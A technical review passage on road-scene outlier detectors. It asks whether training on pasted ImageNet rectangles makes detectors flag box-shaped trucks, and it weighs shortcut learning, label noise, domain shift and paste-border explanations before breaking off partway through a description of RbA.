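# Shape cues in road-scene outlier detectors: why ordinary vehicles are flagged, and whether geometric augmentation helps

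## How road-scene detectors are trained on pasted outliers

Self-driving systems commonly read camera images with neural networks trained to recognize a fixed list of classes, such as road, car, truck, pedestrian and a dozen or so others. An outlier detector is a separate model, or an extra output of the same model, that marks anything in the image that is not on the list, such as a mattress or a stray sheep. Researchers often train these detectors by pasting foreign pictures into ordinary street scenes and labelling the pasted part as unknown. Some have pasted plain rectangles. A truck seen from behind is also roughly rectangular, so a detector trained this way might learn to treat the box shape itself as a sign of an unknown object. The hope is that training with more varied shapes would prevent this.

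Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, trained a detector on pasted rectangles. In one test image, it correctly marked a yellow forklift as unknown, since forklifts are not among the known classes. In another, it wrongly marked trucks as unknown, although they are a known class. The paper shows the trucks among its failure cases but gives no cause.

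### Why a fixed class list needs an outlier map

The network with the fixed list performs semantic segmentation. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes this as "assigning a semantic label like car, road, street sign to each pixel". Most road research uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 2,975 annotated training images. For every pixel the network computes 19 numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. There is no class for "none of these", so the network divides a forklift pixel's probability among road, car, truck and the rest, and labels the pixel with the most probable class. Such models often mislabel unknown objects with high confidence, according to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025).

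A pixel or object that belongs to one of the classes the detector was trained on is an inlier, and anything else is an outlier. The detector gives each pixel in an image a score that rises with the likelihood that it is an outlier. Researchers call the resulting grid of scores a dense outlier map because it covers every pixel. The system then flags every pixel that scores above a chosen threshold.

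The simplest outlier map needs only the segmentation network's output. The outlier score is one minus the probability of the winning class. This baseline works badly. When Bevandić and colleagues pasted photographs of animals into road scenes, it reached an average precision of 6 out of 100 (the measure is explained below). The network's confidence is lowest at borders between classes, so the baseline marked the edge of a pasted animal and missed the inside.

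### Outlier exposure and the two-head loss

The alternative is to show the model some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the technique its name. They worked with whole images rather than pixels, and took their training outliers from a large unrelated collection that shared nothing with the outliers in the test. For an ordinary classifier, training with outlier exposure minimises

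average of −log f_y(x) over inliers + λ × average of H(U; f(x)) over outliers

where f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class y, U is the uniform distribution over all classes, and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. So the first term rewards correct answers on familiar images and the second rewards indecision on foreign ones. The constant λ, 0.5 in their image experiments, sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the share of inliers wrongly flagged while catching 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

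Training on outliers works only if the cues that separate them from normal data also separate outliers nobody has collected. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers.

Bevandić and colleagues carried the idea over to pixels with a two-head model. One network extracts features from the image, and two small output stages, the heads, share them. The first head names the class of each pixel. The second estimates the probability that the pixel is an outlier. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, write out the loss for each head. With x for the image, p for a pixel, y_p for its true class, and o_p equal to 1 for an outlier pixel and 0 for an inlier:

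L_cls = −Σ log P(Y_p = y_p | x), summed over inlier pixels only

L_od = −Σ log P(O_p = o_p | x), summed over inlier and outlier pixels

L = 0.6 L_cls + 0.12 L_od + 0.4 L_aux

The last term, L_aux, is an auxiliary segmentation loss at lower resolutions that makes training faster and more stable. L_cls excludes the outlier pixels, so the first head is never trained to assign a road-scene class to pasted content, such as labeling a dog as a pedestrian. At test time, the second head's prediction overrides the first head's wherever the outlier probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in these experiments.

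L_od treats a truck in a training scene as an inlier. If the second head gives a truck pixel an outlier probability of 0.9, that pixel adds −log 0.1, about 2.3, to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it would add about 0.1. Training therefore penalizes false alarms on trucks, at least on trucks that resemble those in the training scenes. But the loss does not encode why a pixel is an outlier. The label is 1 inside the pasted region and 0 outside it, so any visual cue that predicts the label will lower L_od.

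As an alternative to the second head, Bevandić and colleagues also tried a pixel version of the 2018 recipe, in which a single head learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes on outliers. In 2019 the two-head model beat it on pasted animals, with an average precision of 46.8 against 41.7. When they averaged repeated runs in 2021, the two-head model scored 34.9 ± 6.8 and the single head 33.8 ± 5.1, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. The single head raises false alarms along the borders between classes, while the two-head model is more sensitive to domain shift, a difference between training and test images, such as weather, camera or country, that leaves the classes unchanged.

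### Cutting out a box and pasting it in

For outliers the Zagreb group turned to ImageNet, a very large and varied collection of photographs in which more than half a million images carry a bounding box, an upright rectangle drawn around the main object. The procedure is short:

1. Take the first bounding box in an ImageNet photograph and cut out everything inside it.
2. Shrink or stretch the cutting to 5% of the size of the road scene. (In 2021 some models drew the figure at random between 0.1% and 10%; what that changed is a matter for the experiments on patch size.)
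3. Paste it into the road scene at a random position, in the sky as readily as on the road.
4. Label every pixel of the rectangle as outlier, and leave the labels of the scene around it alone.

A box around a dog also contains the lawn between its legs, so the lawn gets the outlier label too. ImageNet also has classes for taxis and trams, so some pasted "outliers" are vehicles that a road model should treat as inliers. Bevandić and colleagues accepted this noise and tried to outweigh it by making about half of each training batch road images, so that true inlier pixels vastly outnumber the mislabelled ones. The other half consists of ImageNet pictures on their own, with the outlier label inside the box and no label outside it. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) object separately, in their survey *From Pixel to Mask*, that outlier pixels are abnormally common in such training data and may bias the detector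 towards flagging pixels as outliers.

Without pasting, a detector trained on whole ImageNet images fails to find foreign objects inside a road scene. Bevandić and colleagues measured an average precision of 2.9 on pasted animals when such a detector was trained without pasting, and 46.0 when it was trained with pasting. Both models could distinguish an entirely foreign image from a road scene almost perfectly, but only the second had been trained on foreign objects inside road scenes and the borders around them. Pasting is therefore close to indispensable for this kind of detector, although the test outliers were also pasted, which favors a model trained on pasted content.

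The other way to paste is to cut along the object's mask, a pixel-by-pixel tracing of its boundary. This leaves out the lawn around a dog, for example, and gives the pasted region the dog's outline. It requires pixel-level labels, which COCO and ADE20K, two collections of everyday scenes, provide. ImageNet provides boxes, and Bevandić and colleagues cite needing only boxes as an advantage of their method. Cutting along the mask removes the rectangle but leaves a paste border, the seam where the foreign pixels meet the scene, and the object keeps the lighting of its original photograph.

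By 2025, objects were usually cut out with masks. Shoeb and colleagues describe pasting such cutouts from COCO or ADE20K into road images late in training as common, and mention using complete images as a variant. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) blends COCO objects from non-Cityscapes categories into Cityscapes scenes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls pasting object regions from COCO and ADE20K a common strategy, but proposes a method that needs no such training.

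Some recent work criticizes pasting itself. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that pasted objects often clash with the background in illumination, position and scale, and that a model may learn these mismatches. It proposes generating objects with an image model and blending them in. *ClimaOoD* (2025) offers more than 10,000 synthetic images with a module for placing objects consistently in the scene. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) states that the effectiveness of outlier exposure also depends on how diverse and relevant the chosen outliers are.

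So the rectangle hypothesis, in its plain form, applies to detectors trained like the Zagreb ones, but much less obviously to most current detectors. If a detector trained only on sheep and sofas cut out along their masks flags a truck, rectangular pasting cannot be the reason.

### The benchmarks

Four test collections come up again and again in this literature, and they differ in whether a false alarm on a truck costs anything.

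The oldest dataset is *Lost and Found* (2016), which has over 2,000 stereo frames of small hazards such as lost cargo. Its labels cover only the obstacles and the free road. *WildDash* uses dashcam video from all over the world, selected for visual hazards that are likely to cause model errors. It also includes negative test cases, many of them images unrelated to driving. The forklift and the trucks come from the *WildDash* test set.

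*Fishyscapes* (2019) includes a Static part, made by overlaying objects on Cityscapes images, and a Lost & Found part, made by relabelling real frames from the older collection. Shoeb and colleagues left the Static part out of their survey because it resembles outlier exposure, so a detector could do well there by recognising pasted material. The 2021 results from Zagreb are compatible with this. One detector with patch size fixed at 5% reached an average precision of 82.9 on the Static part and 15.7 on the real Lost & Found frames. But the real obstacles are also very small, and Bevandić and colleagues show that their model struggles with small outliers, so the gap is only weak evidence that the detector recognised pasting.

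The fourth, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), contains only real images. Its anomaly track has 100 images, with unknown objects anywhere in the scene. Anything that fits a Cityscapes class counts as normal, so flagging a truck lowers the score. Its obstacle track has 327 images and scores only the road surface and the obstacles lying on it, so flagging trucks parked beside the road does not affect the score.

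### What AP and FPR95 measure

Papers in this field mainly report two metrics, average precision (AP, which many papers write as AuPRC) and FPR95. AP combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are outliers, with recall, the share of outlier pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and higher is better. FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outlier pixels, and lower is better.

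Suppose a detector scores 20 outlier pixels and 100 inlier pixels, and retraining it changes only the scores of two hard outlier pixels.

| Pixels | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy outlier | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hard outlier | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Truck (inlier) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Patched road (inlier) | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other inlier | 70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Catching 95% of the 20 outlier pixels means catching 19, so the threshold must be low enough to catch at least one of the two hard ones. Before retraining, that threshold is 0.3. All the truck and patched-road pixels score above it, so the detector wrongly flags 30 of the 100 inlier pixels and FPR95 is 30%. After retraining, a threshold of 0.5 is low enough. FPR95 falls by two thirds, to 10%, because the detector no longer flags the patched road. The truck pixels have the same scores as before, and all of them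 are still flagged.

AP changes little, from 94 to 97 on the usual scale of 100. In both cases the detector finds the first 90% of the outliers without a false alarm. It finds the last 10% at a precision of 20/50 before the change and 20/30 after, so AP goes from 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.97. If the hard pixels had risen to 0.7, AP would be 100 and FPR95 zero, even with the trucks still at 0.6. A system that raises the alarm at 0.5, as the Zagreb models do, would still flag the trucks.

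One of the two measures can also improve while the other worsens. When Bevandić and colleagues varied the scale of whole training images, AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found rose from 13.2 to 25.4, but FPR95 worsened from 71.9% to 90.0%. FPR95 depends on the few hardest outliers, so it can worsen even when a detector improves on most outliers.

A low false-positive rate can also be misleading. In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels and the scored road fills 39%. An FPR95 of 1% there would mean false alarms over an area more than three times that of the obstacles.

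Neither number indicates which inliers the detector flags. Showing that a change in training has stopped false alarms on trucks requires counting flagged truck pixels before and after the change, at a fixed threshold.

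## Why a detector could learn the box shape, and what else could explain the errors

Training on pasted rectangles could teach a detector to treat a box shape as evidence of an outlier. The pasted outliers all have the same outline, and that outline predicts the outlier label. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the label, but some inliers, such as the back of a box truck, have the same outline. If all of this holds, the detector will give box-shaped vehicles a higher outlier score than their content alone would produce. Such a rule is a shortcut because it predicts the training labels but not the property the model is meant to detect. The Zagreb group did not test this argument, so it rests on the details of their training procedure and on what is known about neural networks in general.

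### From pasted boxes to flagged trucks

In the Zagreb procedure, every outlier inside a road scene is an upright rectangle, and it remains one through the rest of the training pipeline. Bevandić and colleagues take random 512 × 512 crops after pasting and flip some of them left to right, but neither step changes that shape. Drawing the patch size at random changes the area but not the rectangular outline.

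The other half of each batch, however, consists of standalone ImageNet pictures, where the labelled box has no visible edge because the photograph continues beyond it. A box around a dog can fill half of such a picture, whereas a pasted patch fills 5% of a road scene, so most outlier pixels in training may well have no visible box around them. This weakens the argument that a detector could learn the box shape but doesn't refute it, because a network can easily distinguish road scenes from other photographs, and every outlier in the training road scenes is a box.

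There the outline matches the label exactly because the same step creates both. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* that if a benchmark's inliers A and outliers B are both public, its results cannot show whether a method separates A from everything else or has only learned to separate A from B. They kept most of their test images secret for this reason. An outlier pasted from B can differ from A in many ways, including its box outline.

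The Zagreb network scores each pixel separately, so it can use a patch's outline only if information about the edges reaches the pixels inside. In a scene of 512 × 1,024 pixels, a square patch covering 5% of the area is about 162 pixels wide, so its centre is 81 pixels from the nearest edge. The network pools features over wide windows to supply context, so the information can reach the centre. Work on factory inspection also provides some evidence that networks can learn the shape of a patch. *CutPaste* (2021) trains a network to distinguish untouched images from those with a large rectangle pasted in and those with a long, thin "scar" pasted in, and the learned features separated the three groups. However, that network was trained to predict the patch type, whereas an outlier detector could do its task without learning it.

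The rear of a box truck is the most obvious inlier with the same outline. Traffic signs and shop windows are boxes too, but most are much smaller than a 5% patch. A truck seen at an angle is no longer an upright rectangle. If the outline causes the errors, detectors should falsely flag trucks seen square-on more often than trucks seen from the front corner, which would be easy to check.

### Why networks take shortcuts

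A loss function rewards any cue that predicts the label, but this does not determine which cue a network will use when several do. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

They built artificial datasets in which two hidden features, a "core" one and a "shortcut" one, both carried information about the label. The core feature alone gave the right answer 90% of the time, and they made the shortcut less reliable but easier to extract, by scaling up its signal. Then they measured

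shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model on the shortcut − reliance of the statistically optimal classifier

Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance matters because using a second correlated cue is often optimal. Nonlinear networks showed a clear bias, which grew with more layers. When the less reliable feature was available enough, the networks relied on it more than on the more reliable one.

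Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified network with one hidden layer. It uses a feature's availability, a, and its predictive strength, μ, which rises with the share of cases the feature predicts correctly. A linear network is not biased toward more available features. A network of ReLU units, the standard nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A feature that is right 98% of the time has a μ of 2.05, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.6 times as available. The derivation needs several approximations and covers only two features, so this figure can't be used to predict how a real detector behaves.

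Size in the image is one source of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network tended to rely on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable predictor. They found something similar in *Waterbirds*, a set of images in which the bird type usually matches a land or water background. As the match became more reliable in training, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

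This theory makes it likely that a detector will rely too heavily on some incidental feature of pasting, but the rectangular outline is a poor candidate because it is less available than other cues. To use the outline, the network has to combine four edges across a wide area, while foreign texture is present at every pixel of the patch and the paste border is visible in any small window that crosses it. Hermann and colleagues also cite studies in which networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture. Other researchers have directly measured whether road-scene networks do so too.

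### The box cue in numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how an outline could make the difference in whether a detector flags one vehicle and not another. Suppose that 5% of pixels in road scenes are outliers, and that 98% of outlier pixels but only 2% of inlier pixels lie inside a box outline. Out of 1,000 pixels, 49 of the 50 outliers and 19 of the 950 inliers are in a box. Based on the outline alone, a boxed pixel has a 49-in-68 chance of being an outlier, or 72%.

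To add texture it is easier to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a pixel is an outlier divided by the probability that it is not. If the cues are independent within each group, their contributions simply add up:

log-odds = ln(0.05 / 0.95) + ln(0.98 / 0.02) + texture = −2.94 + 3.89 + texture

Suppose the texture of a familiar car contributes −5, strong evidence for an inlier, while the texture of an unfamiliar trailer, which the training labels would count as part of a truck, contributes only −0.5. If researchers retrain the detector on varied outlines, so that only 20% of outlier pixels lie in a box, the outline contributes ln(0.20 / 0.02), or 2.30.

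| Region, all with a box outline | Prior | Outline | Texture | Log-odds | Outlier probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car | −2.94 | +3.89 | −5.00 | −4.05 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar trailer | −2.94 | +3.89 | −0.50 | +0.45 | 0.61 |
| Same trailer, varied outlines | −2.94 | +2.30 | −0.50 | −1.14 | 0.24 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags the trailer before the change and not after it. The car is safe either way.

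By the same arithmetic, a detector that depends on box outlines should miss outliers with other shapes as well as flag trucks, because if a box outline counts for an outlier, its absence must count against one. For example, suppose a real sheep on the road has foreign texture worth +5. Under the original training, its outline contributes −3.89, which lowers the outlier probability to 0.14, so the detector misses it. After training with varied outlines, the missing box contributes only −0.20, and the probability is 0.86.

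The Zagreb detector was trained on rectangles, but it mostly detects objects without a rectangular frame, at least when they are pasted. It did very well on the Static part of Blum and colleagues' benchmark, where the objects were cut out along segmentation masks and so should have no such frame. The box therefore cannot be a necessary cue for that detector. It could still add to a truck's score, though, and average precision may not show this.

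Two of the example's assumptions are doubtful, and one is the 5% outlier share. Chan and colleagues report 13.8% outlier pixels and 82.2% inlier pixels in their own anomaly data, compared with 0.23% and 81.13% in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. With those ratios as the prior, the trailer's outlier probability would be 0.83 for the first dataset and 0.08 for the second. However, a trained detector takes its prior from the training data, not the test data, and in the Zagreb batches the standalone ImageNet pictures push the outlier share above 5%.

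The other assumption is that shape and texture act as independent cues. Box-shaped inliers are mostly vehicles, signs and windows, and each kind has its own typical texture. A deep network can learn the combination "box outline with truck texture" and treat it as normal, rather than adding up separate cues.

The evidence is better for the last row of the table, where a less reliable cue loses weight. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid a texture on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and varied how often the texture matched the object's class in training. They then tested on images in which texture and object disagreed. For simple classifiers trained on top of fixed, pretrained networks, accuracy was 0.569 when the texture had matched at chance level (10%), 0.449 when it had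 matched 75% of the time, and 0.114 when it had always matched. Most of the drop in accuracy came between 75% and 100%, so even modest variety in the training outliers might help a good deal.

When Park and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, however, accuracy fell to 0.088 when the texture matched the label 75% of the time, from 0.305 when it matched only at chance level. The benefit was also fragile, since one further epoch (one pass through the data) with a highly predictive texture cut the 0.305 to 0.047. By analogy, training on varied outlines and then fine-tuning on rectangles would probably bring the shortcut back. This is only an analogy, because their shortcut was a texture and the true label depended on the object, whereas the suspected shortcut here is a shape.

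### Trucks are in the training data too

The main objection to the argument is that the loss penalizes false alarms on cars and trucks in the training scenes, so training should correct the rule. Both Cityscapes and Vistas, the larger street-scene collection that the Zagreb group mainly used for its inliers, contain many vehicles.

The usual reply is that the correction is weakest for rare vehicles, which follows from the loss function. With cross-entropy, each pixel pushes its own log-odds by the difference between its label and its current outlier probability. In the made-up example of a million pixels, 49,000 are boxed outliers that the detector currently scores at 0.9. Together they push the weight of the box cue up by 49,000 × 0.1 = 4,900. Of the 19,000 boxed inlier pixels, 18,900 belong to familiar objects scored at 0.02 and 100 belong to unfamiliar trailers scored at 0.61. The familiar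 objects push the weight down by 18,900 × 0.02 = 378, and the trailers push it down by 100 × 0.61 = 61.

Common vehicles do little to correct the box rule because their texture already keeps their scores low, leaving almost no error to correct. The trailers have large errors but too few pixels to have much effect. Later in training, once the detector scores the boxed outliers at 0.99, their push towards the rule drops to 490, close to the 439 pushing against it. A large network may also memorise its few training trailers, which would remove the training error without helping it on new trailers.

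Some vehicles don't count towards the training loss. Street-scene datasets mark certain regions "ignore", such as the bonnet of the camera car, and Bevandić and colleagues leave those pixels out of both losses. The standard 19-class version of Cityscapes treats caravans and some trailers this way. A detector trained on these labels is never corrected for flagging a caravan, but the caravan is then outside the known classes, so strictly speaking flagging it is not a mistake.

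Objects in the training images may affect a detector even when their pixels are unlabelled. Bevandić and colleagues noticed that a detector trained on Vistas alone flagged windscreen wipers, while one whose training images also included wipers, marked "ignore", accepted them. They suspect that the ignored pixels still influence the shared features. This observation is based on a few images, so it is at most a hint.

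The reply saves the shape hypothesis, but it implies that false alarms should concentrate on vehicles with few training pixels. We would expect the same pattern if shape played no role, so finding it would not favor either explanation.

### Four other explanations

Label noise is the most direct alternative to the box-shape explanation. Besides taxis and trams, ImageNet has classes for trailer trucks, moving vans and garbage trucks, so the detector learns from some trucks labelled as outliers. Bevandić and colleagues reply that true inliers vastly outnumber such pixels. That is convincing for cars and road surface, but much less so for articulated lorries, which may not be very common in the street scenes.

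Bevandić and colleagues' own results show that noise of this general kind does harm. The detector was more sensitive to domain shift when the outliers were whole ImageNet pictures, backgrounds included, than when they were bounding boxes only. Segmentation accuracy (the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100) was also lower, at 43.7 against 47.2. They blame the sky, vegetation and road in the backgrounds. They did not repeat the experiment with the vehicle classes deleted from ImageNet, which would show whether fewer trucks are flagged.

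The simplest explanation may be that unusual vehicles are rare inliers. The detector was trained on few tank trucks, so it scores the surface of one as unusual, whatever the outline. In the example above, changing the trailer's texture score from −0.5 to +3 gives a probability of 0.51 with no contribution from the outline.

Domain shift can make any object look foreign, including an ordinary truck. Bevandić and colleagues tested how well the two-head detector could tell unrelated photographs from WildDash road scenes, which come from varied cameras and countries. Its average precision was 99.3 when trained on Vistas but only 66.6 when trained on Cityscapes alone, and in the examples they show, the Cityscapes-trained detector marked entire WildDash scenes as outliers. Overexposure reduced segmentation accuracy by 35% for the two-head model and 24% for the single-head model, while lens distortion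 reduced it by 22% and 7% respectively. Blum and colleagues also saw many false alarms in places that looked different from Cityscapes. If domain shift explains why trucks are flagged, the false alarms should usually extend to the road and buildings around them.

The last alternative explanation is the border left by pasting. In *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste* (2018), one network pastes objects into new scenes and a second network classifies the results as real or fake. The second network can detect a paste that includes the whole bounding box from a narrow band of context around the object, because the background changes abruptly at the edges of the box. *Med-Scout* (2026), which trains models on medical scans with patches of wrong anatomy, adds noise along the boundary of each patch so that the models cannot rely on sharp edges to find it.

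The appearance of pasted objects also matters in road scenes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes synthetic outliers placed under proper lighting as significantly harder to detect than the cut-and-paste outliers of Fishyscapes. In 2019 Blum and colleagues improved how they blended objects from the web into their images, matching brightness and colour and adding blur. Between the March and June versions, the average precision of their best method on that data fell from 78.9 to 41.9. However, the objects also changed between versions, and one detector trained on unlabelled image regions improved from 52.9 to 56.8.

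The paste border can explain why detectors do well on pasted test outliers, but a truck in a real photograph has no such border. To explain a flagged truck this way, we would have to assume that a hard, straight edge, such as that of a white trailer against trees, resembles a paste border. This assumption is plausible, but it is very close to the shape hypothesis, and only a careful experiment could separate the two.

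### Experiments that would separate them

Three manipulations would largely test whether the box shape causes the errors. One is to paste inlier content, such as a piece of wall from another Cityscapes image, into a scene as a rectangle and see whether the trained detector flags it. Another is to retrain the detector with the same outliers cut along their masks. The third is to change the outline of a truck in a test image while keeping its texture, for instance by rounding the corners of its box.

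| Explanation | Inlier content pasted as a rectangle | Same outliers cut along masks | Truck outline altered, texture kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box outline | Flagged | Fewer false alarms on box-like vehicles | Score falls |
| Label noise | Flagged only if it resembles a mislabelled class, such as a taxi | No change on vehicles | No change |
| Rare inlier | Not flagged if the content is common | No change | No change, or a rise because the truck looks stranger |
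| Domain shift | Not flagged if both images come from the training domain | No change | No change |
| Paste border | Flagged | Little change, since a seam remains | No change if the new edge is equally sharp |

None of these tests separates the explanations as well as the table implies. A pasted rectangle of wall has both a box outline and a seam, so a flag there would support either explanation. Pasting the same wall as an irregular blob helps, because a detector that relies on seams should still flag it, while one that relies on boxes should not. Altering a truck's outline can also leave a seam, so the result should be compared with an edit of the same size inside the truck that leaves the outline unchanged.

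Cutting along masks changes more than the outline. It removes the lawn around the dog, and with it much of the label noise in the background, and it makes the outliers smaller. If the object fills 60% of its box, the outlier share drops from 5% to 3%. In the example, the trailer's probability then falls from 0.61 to 0.48, just below the threshold, even though the outline's weight is unchanged. A fair comparison would enlarge the cutouts to the original area and keep the background in, perhaps by cutting each box with another object's mask.

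Using different outliers in the two conditions would be worse still. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation by Leveraging Synthetic-Unknown Data*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2021) divided 12 classes of a synthetic street dataset into four groups of three and used one group at a time as training outliers. AUROC, the chance that a random outlier pixel scores higher than a random inlier pixel, ranged from 80.7% to 97.0%, and FPR95 ranged from 79.1% down to 13.3%. Part of the spread may come from the test data, where the share of outlier pixels also seems to have varied, from 1.5% to 5.3%. Even so, comparing ImageNet boxes with COCO cutouts, the two most readily available materials, would reveal very little about outlines.

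A few WildDash test images resemble the first manipulation because they have black rectangles in front of the road scene. Bevandić and colleagues show that their detector marks these rectangles as outliers, while *MSeg*, a model whose outlier training used densely labelled datasets and no pasted boxes, does not. This result fits the box hypothesis, but it fits explanations based on the other cues equally well, because a featureless black area is also foreign content with a hard edge.

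Researchers could also paste inlier rectangles into training scenes and label them as inliers. If each scene had as many pasted inlier pixels as pasted outlier pixels, the share of inlier pixels inside a box would rise from 2% to about 7%, and the trailer in the example would fall to 0.30. The seam would also become a much weaker cue, so a drop in false alarms would point to pasting as a cause but wouldn't show whether the detector had relied on the outline or the border. The closest published work is on factory inspection. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) introduces RePaste, a training method that pastes image regions back in so that the model learns to accept normal regions it would otherwise flag. RePaste had the best average score of the methods compared, 97.02%, which the paper attributes to the model no longer flagging dust and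 small variations in texture. Those errors concern surface appearance, and the effect of such training on a box-shaped truck has not been measured.

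## Published cases of ordinary objects flagged as outliers

Among their failure cases, Bevandić and colleagues (2019) show trucks flagged as outliers, in a figure that compares a two-head model with a single-head model. Both models have the same feature extractor and learned from the same road scenes and the same pasted ImageNet boxes. According to the caption, only the two-head model wrongly flags the trucks, while both models miss birds on the road and swap the road and sky labels in another image. So in the truck scene, the same rectangles seem to have led to the error in one model and not in the other. Pasting boxes is therefore not enough by itself to get a truck flagged. How the model turns its features into an outlier score also matters.

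In another scene, the single-head model also flags distant trucks, along with thin poles. The trucks are far smaller than a patch covering 5% of the image, and the poles look nothing like one. Low confidence on small objects is a likelier explanation than resemblance to a patch, since this model flags whatever it cannot classify with confidence. Bevandić and colleagues note that it makes more false detections than the two-head model in typical traffic.

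### The tank truck and the rejected images

In the 2019 paper, Bevandić and colleagues also show a tank truck, which they call an atypical example of a truck, to illustrate "uncommon variations", one of the WildDash hazards. They do not report that either model flagged it, so it is not a documented second case of the same error. A flagged tanker would also fit the box hypothesis poorly, because a tank is rounded and a box truck has corners.

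On images with uncommon variations, segmentation accuracy fell by 8% for the two-head model and 7% for the single-head model, much less than it fell on overexposed images. These figures are averaged over all classes, so a small drop can hide a serious problem with a rare class such as truck.

In their supplement, Bevandić and colleagues also compared two-head models trained with the same pasted boxes but different inlier images. The model trained on Vistas alone coped better with one unusual vehicle than the model trained on Vistas and Cityscapes together, even though the second model had the higher average precision on pasted animals (53.7 against 46.8). The difference must come from the inlier images or from chance variation between training runs. A single vehicle is weak evidence, but it suggests that changing the road scenes can change how a model handles a vehicle even when the pasted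 boxes stay the same.

The largest false alarms cover entire images. Under severe overexposure or lens distortion, the two-head model tends to mark every pixel as an outlier, although it copes with milder cases. A flagged truck in such an image is not evidence about box shapes, because the road around it is flagged too. Bevandić and colleagues also attribute much of the low average precision on pasted animals to this problem, because the detector cannot rank a pasted animal above a road scene that looks equally unfamiliar.

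Newer detectors still perform poorly on images with unfamiliar camera geometry. *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors built for ordinary cameras on 360-degree images, which bend straight edges and contain far more background. Its examples show additional false alarms from two of the detectors, RbA and Mask2Anomaly, both described below. The paper's own method, which adds a model trained on images and text, had an FPR95 21.4 percentage points lower than RbA's on one of its two new test sets. However, RbA had no training on panoramas, so the comparison mostly measures domain shift.

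### The black rectangles

The two-head model flags the black rectangles in the WildDash test images, and MSeg does not. At first this seems like the best evidence that a detector has learned to respond to a box shape.

MSeg's weakness in outlier detection seems specific to foreign patches in front of a road, which is how Bevandić and colleagues describe it. On the benchmark's negative images, its higher-resolution version outscored the two-head model in the 2021 comparison, 65.0 to 47.7.

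The two-head model's better result here has a legitimate explanation. A black rectangle belongs to none of the 19 classes, so flagging it is correct, and pasting had prepared the model for foreign content inside a road scene. The 2019 models also flagged images of toy bricks, digital noise and text, although ImageNet nominally contains none of these. Those images have no box standing out against a road, so the detector can evidently recognise foreign content without that cue.

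But the rectangles also resemble the training patches more than anything else in the test set does, and because they have no texture, a detector has to rely on their outline more than it would for a dog or a sofa. A detector that had learned "a box in a road scene is an outlier" would give the same result on them as one that had learned "this is not road, car or building". Testing on an irregular black blob would show which rule a detector had learned.

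The comparison with MSeg doesn't isolate the effect of pasting either, because the models differ in many other ways. The larger MSeg model has 65.8 million parameters, compared with 17.4 million in the Zagreb model, and it works at a higher resolution. MSeg was also trained on two additional road datasets, while the Zagreb model was trained on 70 WildDash validation images that MSeg did not use. Any of these differences could affect how a model treats a black patch.

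### RbA and the missed tractors

A model with separate heads for classification and outlier detection can flag a truck that it has classified correctly. For example, the first head might give a pixel a 0.9 probability of being truck while the second gives it a 0.6 probability of being an outlier, and the second head's output takes precedence. In 2021 Bevandić and colleagues tried multiplying the outlier probability by one minus the probability of the most probable class. In this example the product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the pixel is no longer flagged. They introduced the product to find small obstacles, and it raised average precision on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test from 21.2 to 30.9, but they did not measure its effect on trucks.

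RbA, short for "rejected by all", goes further and drops the second head. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, define an outlier as something that every known class rejects. They start from Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and classifies each region as a whole. It does this with 100 "object queries", learned vectors that each produce one region and one set of class probabilities. For a given pixel, the support for class k is

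L_k = Σ P_n(k) × M_n, summed over the queries n

where M_n is how strongly the pixel belongs to query n's region, and P_n(k) is the probability that this region is of class k. The outlier score is then

RbA = −Σ tanh(L_k), summed over the known classes k

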